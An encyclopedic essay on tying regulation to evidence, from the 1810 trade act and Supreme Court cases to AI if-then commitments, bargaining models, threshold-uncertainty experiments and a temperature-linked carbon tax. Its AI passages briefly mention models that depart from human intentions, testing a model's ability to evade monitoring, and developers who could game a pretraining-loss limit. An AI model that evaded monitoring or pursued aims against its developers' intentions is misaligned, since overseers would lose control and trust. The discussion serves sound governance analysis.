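# Precommitment in technology regulation: tying future rules to evidence instead of forecasts

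## What it means to bind future regulation to evidence

A precommitment is a decision made now that fixes what one will do later, or makes it hard to change. A regulator can tie a precommitment to evidence by naming an observation in advance and stating what will follow if someone makes it. The United States Congress was writing laws of this kind in the 1790s. This approach appeals to people who disagree about when a danger will arrive. Since 2023, AI companies have used it in "if-then commitments", which are promises that if a model has dangerous capabilities, they will either put matching safeguards in place or hold the model back.

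Suppose a government has banned cattle imports from a country with cattle plague, and wants to lift the ban once the danger is over. It can act on a forecast, lifting the ban when its vets predict that the outbreak is about to die out. It can set a date, so that the ban ends on 1 May. Or it can set an evidence condition, so that the ban ends once the exporting country has gone twelve months without a confirmed case.

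The first version is only as good as the vets' prediction. The second, a date-based rule, reopens the ports on 1 May even if the plague is then at its height, and keeps them shut through April even if the plague died out in February. The third works without anyone knowing when the plague will end, but somebody still has to count the cases. It also still involves some forecasting, because the choice of twelve months over six depends on a belief about how long the disease can stay hidden.

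### The parts of the rule

The third version has a default, which is the rule in force until the evidence comes in. It also has an indicator, which is the quantity or test result that the regulator watches, and a threshold, which is the value of the indicator at which a response is due. A finder of fact decides whether the indicator has reached the threshold, and this official judgement is called a finding. The arrangement also includes a way to amend or end it, which may include an escape clause, a stated exception that releases the regulator. If the response follows without any further decision, the evidence condition is called a trigger.

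An early American law illustrates all of these. Britain and France were at war, and both had issued edicts against neutral shipping. In 1809, Congress barred imports from both countries. When that ban expired on 1 May 1810, Congress replaced it with a conditional offer. The U.S. Supreme Court's *The Cargo of the Brig Aurora, Burnside, claimant, v. United States* (1813) reproduces the text of the offer.

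| Part | Cattle example | Act of 1 May 1810 |
|---|---|---|
| Default | No imports | Imports lawful from both countries |
| Indicator | Confirmed cases | The two countries' edicts on neutral shipping |
| Threshold | None for twelve months | One country's edicts "cease to violate the neutral commerce of the United States" |
| Finder of fact | Chief veterinary officer | The President, by proclamation |
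| Response | Ports reopen | After three months the import ban revives against the other country, unless it has followed suit |
| Amending or ending | A new law | The offer lapses on 3 March 1811; Congress can pass a new act |

On 2 November 1810 President James Madison, in *Proclamation—Suspension of Prohibition of Trade with France*, declared that the French edicts had ceased to violate American commerce the day before. Britain did not follow, and the ban on British goods revived on 2 February 1811. The finding was wrong: France went on seizing ships under its decrees, and American diplomats were still dealing with the problem a year later. Madison had made a similar mistake in April 1809, when he proclaimed that Britain had withdrawn its edicts. He had relied on an arrangement with the British envoy, David Erskine, which London then disavowed. Both times the President relied on a foreign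 government's word, and the rule contained no test of whether the seizures had stopped.

A rule can also fail when everyone reports honestly. A miss occurs when harm arrives but the indicator has not reached the threshold, as when infected cattle come from a country that has not yet diagnosed a case. A false alarm occurs when the indicator reaches the threshold but there is no danger. Rules that impose a restriction also need enough lead time, which is the time between the condition being met and the harm occurring. A ban that starts with the first confirmed case abroad does little good if infected animals are already at sea.

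Some laws appear to make a rule depend on evidence but still rely on a forecast. In 1866 Congress banned imports of cattle and allowed the Secretary of the Treasury to suspend the ban for any country once the Secretary determined that imports would not tend to spread disease. The act specified no indicator or threshold, and it left the Secretary to predict whether imports would tend to spread disease.

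### Discretion, expiry dates and reviews

Under discretion, the regulator chooses how to respond when the time comes. A 1794 act let the President lay an embargo on shipping "whenever, in his opinion, the public safety shall so require", and lift it when he thought proper. Congress could switch quickly between discretion and a condition tied to evidence. In June 1798 it suspended trade with France and allowed the President to restore it if France disavowed its attacks on American ships and was found to refrain from them. Eight months later, in February 1799, a new act replaced that condition and let him restore trade whenever he deemed it "expedient and consistent with the interest of the United States".

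A sunset clause ends a rule on a set date unless the legislature renews it. The 1809 import ban had one, and it lapsed in May 1810 with both sets of edicts still in place. A sunset clause forces the legislature to decide again but doesn't guide that decision. A duty to review requires the regulator to examine evidence, but the regulator may do nothing in response.

Lynne Kiesling and Yoon-Ho Alex Lee, in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *Epistemic Humility as a Principle of Adaptive Regulation*, also treat these as separate tools. Their list includes retrospective review, sunset provisions and pilot programmes, as well as "contingent-effectiveness clauses", which come closest to an evidence condition. They base their case for all of these tools on the work of the economist Friedrich Hayek. Public consultation can gather knowledge scattered among many people, but a regulator also needs knowledge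 that does not yet exist when it writes the rule, such as how firms will adapt. They conclude that rules should stay provisional. An evidence condition only partly fits that advice, because it leaves the outcome open but fixes the regulator's response in advance.

American practice makes little use of either. Federal agencies put great effort into predicting a rule's costs and benefits before they issue it and much less into checking them afterwards, according to *Evidence-First Regulation* (2026), a paper from George Washington University's Regulatory Studies Center. Executive orders require agencies to review old rules, but nothing in the ordinary process ties that review to the original predictions. The paper attributes this to incentives, since modelling is the work that an agency can most easily document, and reviewers can most easily audit, on the day the rule is issued. One study it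 cites, by Art Fraas, Elizabeth Kopits and Ann Wolverton, reviewed thirteen environmental regulations and found that for nearly 70 percent of them, firms had complied in ways the agency had not anticipated.

The best developed exception is the Environmental Protection Agency's recurring review of its air quality standards, but even those reviews follow a set schedule. The GW Regulatory Studies Center considers this a gap. It proposes that each rule include a plan for what the agency will measure and when it will review the rule. These reviews would be scheduled but nonbinding, so an agency could follow the plan fully and learn more without committing to any particular response.

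### Why a regulator would want to bind itself

The case for committing in advance rests on time inconsistency, the problem that a regulator may not want to carry out a plan when the time comes, even if it was the best plan when the regulator announced it. If the only aim were to learn from evidence, the regulator could watch the indicator and then do whatever seemed best, without promising anything beforehand.

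The usual illustration of precommitment is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens but knew their song would make him steer for the rocks, so he had his crew tie him to the mast. In *Ulysses Revisited* (2000), the social theorist Jon Elster distinguishes the reasons people bind themselves from the devices they use. They do it to guard against passion, changes in their own preferences and time inconsistency. They can remove an option, attach a penalty to it, delay access to it or keep themselves from learning that it exists. The economist Thomas Schelling described the same behaviour in his 1982 lectures on self-command, published in *The Tanner Lectures on Human Values*. He said that people who cannot get up when the alarm goes off behave as if two selves took turns in command.

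*An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) had earlier shown that binding oneself can also change what other people do. Suppose a buyer wants a house for $16,000 but would pay up to $20,000. If the seller knows this, the buyer can't credibly refuse to pay more than $16,000. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party to forfeit $5,000 if he does. A price of $16,001 would now cost him $21,001, more than the house is worth to him, so the seller can only take $16,000 or lose the sale. Schelling recognized that the seller can get around this by paying the third party to call off the bet.

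Threats work the same way. Someone who threatens an act that would hurt both sides never wants to carry it out, and gains only if the other side believes the threat. Schelling described the resulting paradox: "The more certain the contingent fulfillment is, the less likely is actual fulfillment."

Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott brought this problem into the theory of government policy in *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977). Their main example outside economics proper is a flood plain. The government would prefer that nobody build there and announces that it will not pay for levees. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the houses are worth 5 to their owners, levees cost 8, and floods without levees would do damage of 12. If people believe the announcement, nobody builds and the total is 0. Once the houses stand, the total is −3 with levees and −7 without them, so the government pays. People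 foresee this and build, and the total is −3. A technology regulator can face the same problem. It announces that it will withdraw a product if a certain harm appears, but by the time the harm appears, hospitals depend on the product and withdrawal looks worse than the harm.

In general form, let π₁ and π₂ be the government's policies in two successive periods, x₁ and x₂ what private people do in them, and S the value of the whole to society. People choose x₁ partly according to the π₂ they expect. When the second period arrives, x₁ is past, and a government doing its best from there picks the π₂ for which

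∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A government able to settle π₂ at the start would add another term before setting the sum to zero:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

The extra term is the effect of the expected later policy on earlier behaviour. In the example, it is the houses that people do not build because they expect no levees. The two answers are the same only if this term is zero, meaning that early choices either do not respond to later policy or do not matter.

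Kydland and Prescott assume a government that has agreed aims and knows exactly what its actions will do. The problem arises because nothing makes the later policymaker count an effect that has already happened, not because the government is ignorant or short-sighted. They add in a footnote that uncertainty is easy to include by letting each decision depend on what people observe. Policymakers therefore face the same temptation to break a plan of the form "if we observe A, we will do B" as to break a plain promise to do B.

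The argument applies only to what the two economists call a game against rational agents, as opposed to a game against nature. Cattle traders act on the import rules they expect, and firms likewise consider future rules when deciding whether to build a business on a product that a regulator may later restrict. Cattle plague doesn't respond to expectations, and if nobody's conduct depended on the import rule either, a government would lose nothing by deciding afresh each month, apart from what it might do under pressure or in a panic, which are among Elster's other reasons for precommitment.

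A regulator can also announce its future conduct without committing to it. In *Macroeconomic Effects of Federal Reserve Forward Guidance*, Campbell, Evans and colleagues (2012) call a central bank's forecast of its own behaviour "Delphic" and a binding promise "Odyssean". They note that a central bank has no equivalent of the rope that bound Odysseus and must rely on its reputation for keeping its word.

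### What the law can and cannot tie down

A legislature can pass a statute that obliges officials to carry out a response they would rather avoid. In the United States, the first objection was that a law that depends on a finding by the President gives the President the power to make law.

The *Aurora* left Liverpool for New Orleans on 16 December 1810, three days after news of Madison's proclamation reached the port. It arrived after the ban on British goods had revived, and the government seized its cargo. Joseph Ingersoll, counsel for the cargo's claimant, argued that Congress had given a proclamation the force of law, and that no merchant could know in advance whether Britain would yield and prevent the ban from taking effect. The government replied that Congress had only "prescribed the evidence which should be admitted of a fact". The U.S. Supreme Court agreed that Congress could revive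 a law "either expressly or conditionally", and the claimant lost the cargo.

In the harder case, *Field v. Clark* (1892), the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the Tariff Act of 1890 against a challenge by importers. The act let in sugar, molasses, coffee, tea and hides free of duty, but required the President to suspend that exemption for any country whose own duties on American goods he deemed "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable". Congress had already fixed the duties that would then apply, such as three cents a pound on coffee. The majority held that Congress cannot delegate the power to make law, but that here the President was the "mere agent" of Congress, charged with finding whether an event had occurred. It quoted a Pennsylvania decision to the effect that useful laws often depend on things no legislature can know when it votes.

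Justice Lamar and Chief Justice Fuller rejected that reasoning, though they agreed with the outcome of the case on other grounds. In their view, the 1810 act had defined a future event and asked the President to ascertain it. They did not consider "reasonable" reciprocity such an event, because whoever decides what is reasonable makes the policy. Their opinion is the more useful guide to drafting, although the distinction is less clear than they suggested. Deciding whether French edicts had "ceased to violate" neutral commerce also took judgement, and Madison judged badly. More recently, Hurwitz and Manne (2023) warn that courts may find an agency's rule arbitrary if it rests expressly on uncertain information, and that rules which change with future events could raise due process concerns.

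None of this binds the legislature. Under a clause in the 1809 act, the law was to continue to a certain time and no longer, but in the *Aurora* case the court held that the clause could not restrict Congress's power to extend the act later. By the same reasoning, Congress is also free to repeal. In March 1811, four months after Madison's finding, Congress changed the terms to spare American-owned goods that had left British ports before 2 February.

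A constitution can bind more firmly. In *Ulysses Unbound*, a chapter of the same book, Elster quotes Spinoza, who admired the Persians for laws that even their kings could not repeal. But *Holmes*, adambrown.info's summary of the political theorist Stephen Holmes, gives two standard objections to constitutional self-binding, that nobody can enforce a promise a body makes to itself and that later generations never consented to it. Elster moved towards the second objection. In the *Preface and Acknowledgments* of Elster (2000), he cites the Norwegian historian Jens Arup Seip's remark that nobody in politics tries to bind themselves, only others. Elster thinks this is too stark but nearer the truth than his own earlier view, and he points out that Ulysses also stopped his rowers' ears with wax. A majority that passes a conditional law is often binding an agency or the next majority.

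Such a law can make backing out harder. Repeal takes votes and time, and Schelling observed that American negotiators gain a firm position when a statute limits them and Congress plainly will not reconvene to change it. Repeal is also public. Schelling borrows Walter Lippmann's image of a jeweller's plate glass window, which anyone can break but not without an uproar. A trigger also changes what happens when nobody acts. Opponents of the response can no longer simply stall, because they have to win a public vote to stop something the law has already set going. Firms that relied on the rule when they invested will also resist repeal.

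Schelling notes that a party that regrets a commitment looks for a reinterpretation under which it never applied, and that vaguer terms make this easier. Similarly, a government that dislikes the response a statute requires can decline to make the finding that triggers it, which is easier than changing the statute. It has little room to do this if the test is twelve months without a confirmed case, but a great deal if the test is "reciprocally unequal and unreasonable."

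## Why people who disagree about dates can accept the same conditional rule

Holden Karnofsky helped develop if-then commitments for AI companies in 2023. In a 2024 primer for the Carnegie Endowment, he argued that such commitments could appeal both to people who expect a dangerous AI capability at any moment and to people who expect it in the distant future or never. His example was an AI model that could coach a novice through making a chemical or biological weapon. The economist Ross McKitrick had already tried to appeal to both sides of the climate debate in a similar way, by proposing a carbon tax tied to measured temperature.

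Karnofsky's argument runs as follows:

1. Both sides agree that if a model has the capability, certain safeguards must be in place. They need not agree on when such a model will exist.
2. People who expect the capability soon expect the rule to bring in those safeguards soon.
3. People who doubt it expect the rule to require little more than running tests.
4. So each side, going by its own forecast, can prefer the rule to losing the argument.

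People who disagree about dates can accept the same conditional rule only if they trust the same indicator, agree on the response, and believe that the response will follow. The lead time also has to be long enough for the response to work.

### A one-year example

Suppose a danger may appear this year. If it does and nobody has acted, it will do harm of 100. A restriction costs 10 and prevents all of the harm, and a test for the danger costs 0.5. Person A puts the chance that the danger appears at 30 percent, and person B puts it at 2 percent. If those chances stayed the same every year, A would expect the danger in a little over three years and B in fifty, so their disagreement about the probability is also a disagreement about dates.

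Without a test, A wants the restriction now because A expects a loss of 10 from it and 30 from doing nothing. B opposes the restriction because B expects a loss of only 2 from doing nothing.

Now add a conditional rule, under which the regulator runs the test and imposes the restriction only if the test finds the danger. Let *p* be the chance of danger, *d* the share of real dangers that the test detects in time, and *f* the share of harmless cases that produce a false alarm. The expected cost of the rule is

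0.5 + *p*[10*d* + 100(1 − *d*)] + (1 − *p*)10*f*.

The bracket covers the loss from a real danger, which is 10 if the test detects it and 100 if the test misses it. The last term is the loss from unnecessary restrictions.

If the test detects 90 percent of real dangers and never raises a false alarm, the term in brackets is 19. A's expected loss under the rule is 0.5 + 0.3 × 19 = 6.2, and B's is 0.5 + 0.02 × 19 = 0.88. Both accept the rule, and both do better than under their own first choice, because the test spares A a restriction that may be unnecessary and protects B if B is wrong.

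| Test and follow-through | Cost to A | Cost to B | Beliefs about the danger at which people accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% detected, no false alarms | 6.2 | 0.88 | 0.6% to 50% |
| 50% detected, no false alarms | 17 (refuses) | 1.6 | 1.1% to 17% |
| 90% detected, 20% false alarms | 7.6 | 2.84 (refuses) | 3% to 44% |
| 80% detected, 8% false alarms | 9.46 | 1.84 | 1.8% to 32% |
| 90% detected, no false alarms, response follows 80% of the time | 11.06 (refuses) | 1.2 | 0.8% to 27% |

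If the test detects only half of real dangers, A would rather restrict now. If it raises false alarms in 20 percent of harmless cases, B would rather do nothing. Each would then reject the rule because of its error rates, without having changed their mind about the date.

Even with the best test in the table, people with extreme beliefs would reject the conditional rule. Someone who puts the probability of danger above 50 percent would restrict at once, and someone who puts it below 0.6 percent would not think the test worth running. The range in between spans a factor of about 80, but real disagreements can be wider. *Robust Technology Regulation* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2024) cites a survey on extreme risks from AI in which the 75th percentile estimate was about 100 times the 25th.

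Whether someone refuses a conditional rule also depends on what would happen without it. A would reject a rule that means a loss of 17 only if A could get the restriction now. If A is losing the political argument, the alternative is to do nothing, which A expects to mean a loss of 30, so A would prefer the rule. Similarly, B would accept a loss of 2.84 to avoid a restriction that means a loss of 10. A conditional rule with a mediocre test is therefore easiest to agree on when neither side is confident of winning.

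### An indicator that both sides trust

The error rates depend on the kind of test, and the most accurate tests are often too slow or dangerous to run. For the weapons example, Karnofsky describes an ideal experiment in which researchers would give people without relevant expertise basic equipment and access to the AI model, ask them to make and release a weapon, and compare them with a group that had no access to the model. Since nobody can run that experiment, researchers could instead set laboratory tasks with a harmless substitute, such as a pathogen that does not spread between people, but this is expensive and slow. They could also have a human expert play a future AI model and advise novices over chat, then turn the transcripts into quicker automated tests.

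In 2024 most testers asked models questions about chemistry and biology. Answering such questions is easier than guiding someone through the real task, so a model that does badly is unlikely to be dangerous, but one that does well may not be dangerous either. These tests therefore produce few misses and many false alarms, which suits A but not B. They can still err in either direction. A model may do well only because it memorised similar questions in training, or do badly until someone finds a better prompt or gives it more tools.

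Models later became good enough that tests stopped giving clear answers. Karnofsky, who joined the AI company Anthropic in January 2025, describes this in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). In May 2025 the company switched on stronger protections because it could no longer make a good case that the risk from weapons advice was low. More than nine months later, despite a well-funded randomised trial, it still had no compelling evidence that the risk was high. Karnofsky calls this the "grey zone" and thinks it was a mistake to imagine a single "risk line" that a company would cross.

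When a test result is unclear, the rule's default determines whether the technology is restricted. The earlier test, which detects 90 percent of dangers without false alarms, might give no clear answer a quarter of the time, whether or not the danger is real. In that case, a rule that allows the technology by default costs A about 12.3 and B about 1.3, while a rule that restricts it by default costs A about 7.3 and B about 3.3. Neither default is acceptable to both, because A would reject the permissive rule in favor of restricting now, which costs A only 10, and B would reject the restrictive rule in favor of doing nothing, which costs B only 2.

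False alarms cause a further problem, because A and B hold different beliefs after the same alarm. Suppose the test detects 90 percent of dangers, has a 20 percent false alarm rate, and has just raised an alarm. A now thinks there is a 66 percent chance that the danger is real, while B thinks the chance is about 8 percent. B therefore expects a harm of about 8 from ignoring the alarm and a cost of 10 from acting on it, so B would want to break the rule even though the agreed observation had occurred.

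People can also want the same kind of limit but disagree about which measurement it should use. In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI, proposed that AI developers compare their models by pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of its training (lower is better). In a passage quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Pachocki acknowledges that publishing OpenAI's figures shows competitors where the company stands, but he thinks the need for shared safety measures is more urgent. Under his proposal, developers would adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and would not cross each limit until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough.

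Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the idea and published his company's figures. But in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), he objects that loss doesn't account for reinforcement learning, the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code. In his figures, as given in 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report on the exchange, the OpenAI models GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of general ability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 against o3's 149. A limit on loss could therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed the more capable o3.

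Kaplan's other objections concern how developers would react. They could adjust their training, with almost no downside, so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed just as capable. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk of producing models that depart from human intentions. An indicator that accurately tracked ability before the rule could therefore stop doing so once a limit depended on it. He proposes that developers also track a model's ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much it speeds up AI research.

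*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that if-then commitments only "partially escape" the need for prediction. People can still disagree about where to set the threshold or whether a model has crossed it, and either disagreement can block action. AI developers have published substantially different thresholds, and outsiders have no reliable way to confirm that a model has reached one.

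### Lead time and the cost of the response

For A, a warning that comes too late is as bad as a miss. If the test gives no false alarms, A accepts the rule only if the test detects at least 76 percent of real dangers in time. A test that detects 90 percent of them falls short if more than about one in six of its warnings come too late.

The usual way to gain lead time is to set the threshold lower, so that the response starts when tests suggest a model is getting close to the dangerous capability, before it clearly has it. Karnofsky calls this a buffer. It gives people time to prepare safeguards, but they will sometimes prepare for a danger that was further away than it looked, or that never comes.

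Suppose a high threshold detects 50 percent of dangers in time with no false alarms, and a low one detects 90 percent with a false alarm rate of 20 percent. A refuses the high threshold and B refuses the low one. If a threshold in between detects 80 percent with a false alarm rate of 8 percent, both barely accept it. A's expected loss is 9.46, compared with 10 for restricting now, and B's is 1.84, compared with 2 for doing nothing. If the test is too crude to allow such a threshold, bargaining over the threshold will not produce an agreement.

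Some dangers have no useful threshold. Karnofsky says if-then commitments suit dangers that people can and should prevent in advance. He thinks they are a poor fit for harms that build up through many small incidents, where it may be better to notice the trend and react to it.

People can also disagree about a conditional rule because of the response it requires. If B believed that even a confirmed danger would do harm of only 5, no test result would persuade B to accept a burden of 10 to prevent it. Waiting for evidence that the danger has arrived would not settle this disagreement about how bad it is.

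Where they agree on the harm, B will accept a restriction costing up to about 72 if detection is 90 percent and there are no false alarms, because B expects the restriction will almost never be imposed. If 5 percent of harmless cases produce false alarms, the most B will accept falls to about 19, because the restriction might then be imposed by mistake.

A conditional rule can also turn out to be harder to follow than people expected when they agreed to it. By 2026, Karnofsky thought Anthropic could not have some of its future safeguards, such as protection against model theft by state-backed attackers, ready in time unless it paused development, possibly for years, or did something with a similar effect. He did not think Anthropic should do this on its own.

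### Whether the response will follow

In the example so far, an alarm always leads to a restriction. If only a fraction *k* of alarms lead to one, and the test detects 90 percent of dangers with no false alarms, A's expected loss under the rule is 30.5 − 24.3*k*. This is below 10 only if *k* is at least about 84 percent. A, who takes the danger more seriously, therefore needs a much more reliable promise than B, who accepts the rule as long as *k* is above about 31 percent.

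With a false alarm rate of 20 percent, B's cost becomes 2.5 + 0.34*k*, so B is better off when the response follows less often. If B or someone who thinks like B is in charge of the finding, A has good reason to worry.

The same incentive can arise inside a company that makes its own findings. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis of the company's 2026 policy, reports that this was one of Anthropic's reasons for changing its earlier rules. Reaching a higher capability threshold would have required very costly safeguards or even a pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare that it had reached one. A stricter response can therefore make the finding less reliable.

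In 2024 Karnofsky wrote that voluntary promises were unlikely to stop companies from racing towards large commercial opportunities, and that the approach would eventually need outside auditors, regulation and probably international coordination. He also suggested that early commitments include an escape clause for a developer whose less careful rivals are about to overtake it. Such a clause makes it easier for companies to sign, but A has to count every case in which they might use it as one where the response does not follow.

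### A speed limit that needs no promise

One way around the problem of trust is to find a rule that the regulator will still want to follow when the time comes. In *Technology Speed Limits*, Koh and Sanguanmoo (2026) look for such a rule in a mathematical model of a regulator and a firm.

In the model, a technology is either good or bad for society, and nobody knows which. In each period, the firm decides how far to scale it up and cannot later scale it back down. People learn about the technology by doing, because a larger scale reveals more about its effects, and by waiting, because some effects take time to show. Learning by doing risks locking in a dangerous technology, while waiting delays the benefits of a good one.

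The firm knows at least as much as the regulator, and the regulator doesn't know what else the firm might learn. The firm is also more eager to go ahead. If a given scale is worth *v* to society, it is worth *g*(*v*) to the firm, where *g*(0) = 0 and *g* is increasing and convex. Convexity means the firm gets an outsized share of the gains, or bears less than its share of the harms, or both.

The regulator can tax, subsidise or forbid any pattern of growth. Koh and Sanguanmoo judge each policy by its worst result across everything the firm might learn and all the preferences of this form it might have. They call a policy robust if no other policy has a better worst result.

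They show that an "adaptive speed limit" is robust. The limit at each date *t* is a cap, written ℓ̄ₜ, equal to how far the regulator would scale the technology if it were running the technology itself, using only its own information. The firm may not exceed the cap, and it pays nothing if it stays at or below it. The cap depends on what the regulator has learned by then, so it can stay the same after bad news and rise after good news.

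Koh and Sanguanmoo first show that no policy can guarantee a better result than the regulator would get by running the technology itself, because the firm might know nothing that the regulator doesn't. They then show that the speed limit always does at least this well. If the firm goes up to the cap, the outcome is what the regulator would have chosen. If it stops short, it has either learned something discouraging or is waiting to find out more. Because the firm is keener on the technology than society is, anything that makes it hold back is also a good reason for society to want it to hold back. In the simplest case, a choice between two scales at one date, society's gain from the firm's restraint is at least 1/*g*′(0) times the firm's own gain, where *g*′(0) is the slope of *g* just above zero.

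Suppose, with invented numbers, that scaling up is worth 10 to society if the technology is good and −20 if it is bad, and that the firm gets the whole gain but bears only half the harm. The firm will want to scale up if it thinks the chance of a good technology is above 50 percent, but the expected value for society is positive only above 67 percent. A firm that puts the chance at 40 percent holds back, which avoids an expected loss of 2 for itself and 8 for society. A firm that puts it at 60 percent would go ahead against society's interests unless a cap stopped it.

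Koh and Sanguanmoo (2024) call this second situation "weak optimism". The firm is just hopeful enough to continue, while a regulator with the same belief would stop. They show that a tax proportional to the amount of research can fail badly here, with no limit on how much society might lose, and that a hard quota prevents this failure. Weak optimism develops when disasters are rare and extreme, because every year without one makes the technology look safer. A regulator that uses the absence of accidents as its indicator can make the same mistake.

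The 2026 paper also shows that if the technology has a finite number of possible scales, the adaptive speed limit is the only policy that is both robust and time-consistent. A policy is time-consistent if, whatever has happened so far, no other policy for the remaining periods would do at least as well in every case and better in some. Other policies can fail this test because the firm stalls or rushes to influence later rules, because the regulator rules out a possibility it was guarding against, or because the regulator loses its reason to follow through as the technology grows. Under the speed limit, the cap at each date is what the regulator would choose at that point anyway, so it doesn't need to bind itself in advance.

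This answers A's worry about broken promises, but only for a regulator that shares society's aims, continues to share them, and can measure the scale of the technology and enforce a hard cap. The model doesn't cover a regulator that gives way to industry pressure.

The result is also of limited help with the disagreement between A and B. Koh and Sanguanmoo assume that the regulator and the firm start with the same belief about the technology, and the regulator uses that belief to set the first cap. The cap would start lower if A were the regulator than if B were. A and B would therefore have to settle their argument about probabilities before writing the rule, which is what Karnofsky's compromise was meant to avoid. Koh and Sanguanmoo also leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how anyone would monitor and enforce them.

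### When several parties must hold back together

Often no single regulator can impose a cap, so several countries or companies have to restrain themselves together. Each then has to consider whether the others will keep their word. The economists Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg studied this situation in experiments with students at the University of Magdeburg.

*Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012) reports an experiment in which 400 students played in groups of ten. Each student had €11 to spend and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and ten at €1 each. Every chip bought paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought too few chips, each member lost €15 from a separate fund of €20. Before buying, the students each proposed a group target and pledged an amount of their own, but neither was binding.

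Students cooperated well when they didn't know how large the loss would be, but poorly when they didn't know how many chips their group needed to avoid it. When they knew that the group needed 150 chips, eight of ten groups avoided the loss. When they knew the threshold but the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, all ten groups avoided it. When the loss was fixed but the threshold could be anywhere from 100 to 200 chips, groups bought only 77 chips on average. Nine of the ten were certain to suffer the loss, and the tenth had a 93 percent chance of suffering it.

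A student who holds back one expensive chip saves €0.95, after giving up the €0.05 that it would have paid them. If the threshold could be anywhere in a range of *R* chips, and the group's total falls within that range, one chip fewer raises the chance of the loss by 1/*R*, at an expected cost of €15/*R*. Each student therefore does better by holding back when *R* is greater than 15/0.95, or about 15.8, although the whole group would be better off if everyone contributed. When the range is narrower, each student has a reason to contribute as long as the others do.

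Barrett and Dannenberg tested this dividing line with 500 students and five versions of the game in *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points* (2014).

| Chips needed | Groups that avoided the loss | Students who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 for certain; the other 6 had at least a 30% chance | 80% |
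| 140 to 160 | None | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | None | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | None for certain; 1 group had a 7% chance | 18% |

The break falls between ranges of 10 and 20 chips, as the calculation predicts. Most students kept their pledges when the range was narrow, but when it was wide, many used pledges to encourage others to contribute and then gave less themselves. Whether people keep a promise can therefore depend on how precisely they know the threshold, even when they all make the promise in the same way.

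These students knew the odds. In a related experiment, reported in *Coordination under threshold uncertainty in a public goods game*, cooperation suffered most when players knew neither the threshold nor the probabilities of its possible values, which is the usual situation with a new technology.

A warning partway through can help, but only if it is precise. In *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, Hurlstone, White and Newell (2025) had 240 people play a ten-round game in groups of six. Each player started with $40 and could put $0, $2 or $4 into a common fund each round. If the fund ended below a threshold, players lost 90 percent of the money they had left. Some groups knew that the threshold was $120. The others knew only that it was between $0 and $240, and some of them learned a narrower range before round six.

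Groups that knew the threshold had, on average, a 90 percent chance of avoiding the loss, compared with 42 percent for groups that knew only the original range. A warning that narrowed the range to $84–$156 made no real difference, at 38 percent. One that narrowed it to $108–$132 raised the chance to 61 percent, but with ten groups in each version this increase was not statistically significant. Only two of those ten groups reached $132, which would have made them completely safe, although the typical group needed only about $2 more from each player. The researchers add that the best way to locate a real threshold is to get closer to it, and by then it may be too late to stop.

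The games involve small sums and anonymous students, so the exact dividing line does not carry over to governments or AI companies, but their logic does show the uses and limits of a precise rule. Countries or companies can write an exact threshold into an agreement even if nobody knows where the real danger begins, which makes it easier to see who has broken the agreement. But in the experiments, people respected a known threshold because falling short of it cost them €15. Barrett writes in *Climate treaties and approaching catastrophes* that "nature herself enforces an agreement" when the danger point is known. Crossing a line that negotiators chose brings no such loss, so a company that believes the real danger is further away can cross it and expect nothing bad to happen.

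The agreement then has to include its own penalty. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which uses trade restrictions to deter countries from staying outside it.

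## A carbon tax that follows the temperature

In 2007 Ross McKitrick, an economist at the University of Guelph, proposed a carbon tax that would rise and fall with the temperature of the air over the tropics. He hoped that people with opposite forecasts of warming would support the same law, because each would expect it to produce the tax rate they wanted. No government has adopted his tax, but in 2008 Switzerland introduced a levy that rose automatically when the country's emissions missed set targets.

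### The formula

McKitrick called his proposal the T3 tax, for "tropical tropospheric temperature". The troposphere is the lowest layer of the atmosphere, and he chose the part of it between 20 degrees north and 20 degrees south. In *Calling the Carbon Bluff* (2007), he set the rate in US dollars per tonne as

tax = 20 × *T*,

where *T* is the region's average temperature anomaly over three years, in degrees Celsius. An anomaly is a departure from a baseline, in this case the average for 1979–1998. Two teams calculate it from satellite data, one at the University of Alabama in Huntsville (UAH) and one at the company Remote Sensing Systems (RSS). In May 2007 the UAH figure was 0.18 and the RSS figure was 0.29. Their average was 0.235, which gave a tax of $4.70.

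Projections from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN's climate science body, implied that this region would warm by 0.2 to 1.2°C per decade. The tax would then rise by $4 to $24 per decade, reaching about $13 to $53 by 2027. At the upper end, it would pass $200 in the 2080s. McKitrick expected a much smaller increase. The averaged satellite series had risen by only about 0.08°C over the previous decade, a pace that would add $1.60 to the tax per decade. If the region cooled below its baseline, the tax would become a subsidy.

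Published versions of the proposal differ on the unit. *Calling the Carbon Bluff* applies the rate per tonne of "carbon equivalent", while the version that the economics website Econlib quotes applies it per tonne of carbon dioxide. Burning a tonne of carbon produces about 3.67 tonnes of carbon dioxide, so the starting rate in the first version was about $1.28 per tonne of carbon dioxide. The second version fits McKitrick's projection of more than $200 per tonne of carbon dioxide by 2100.

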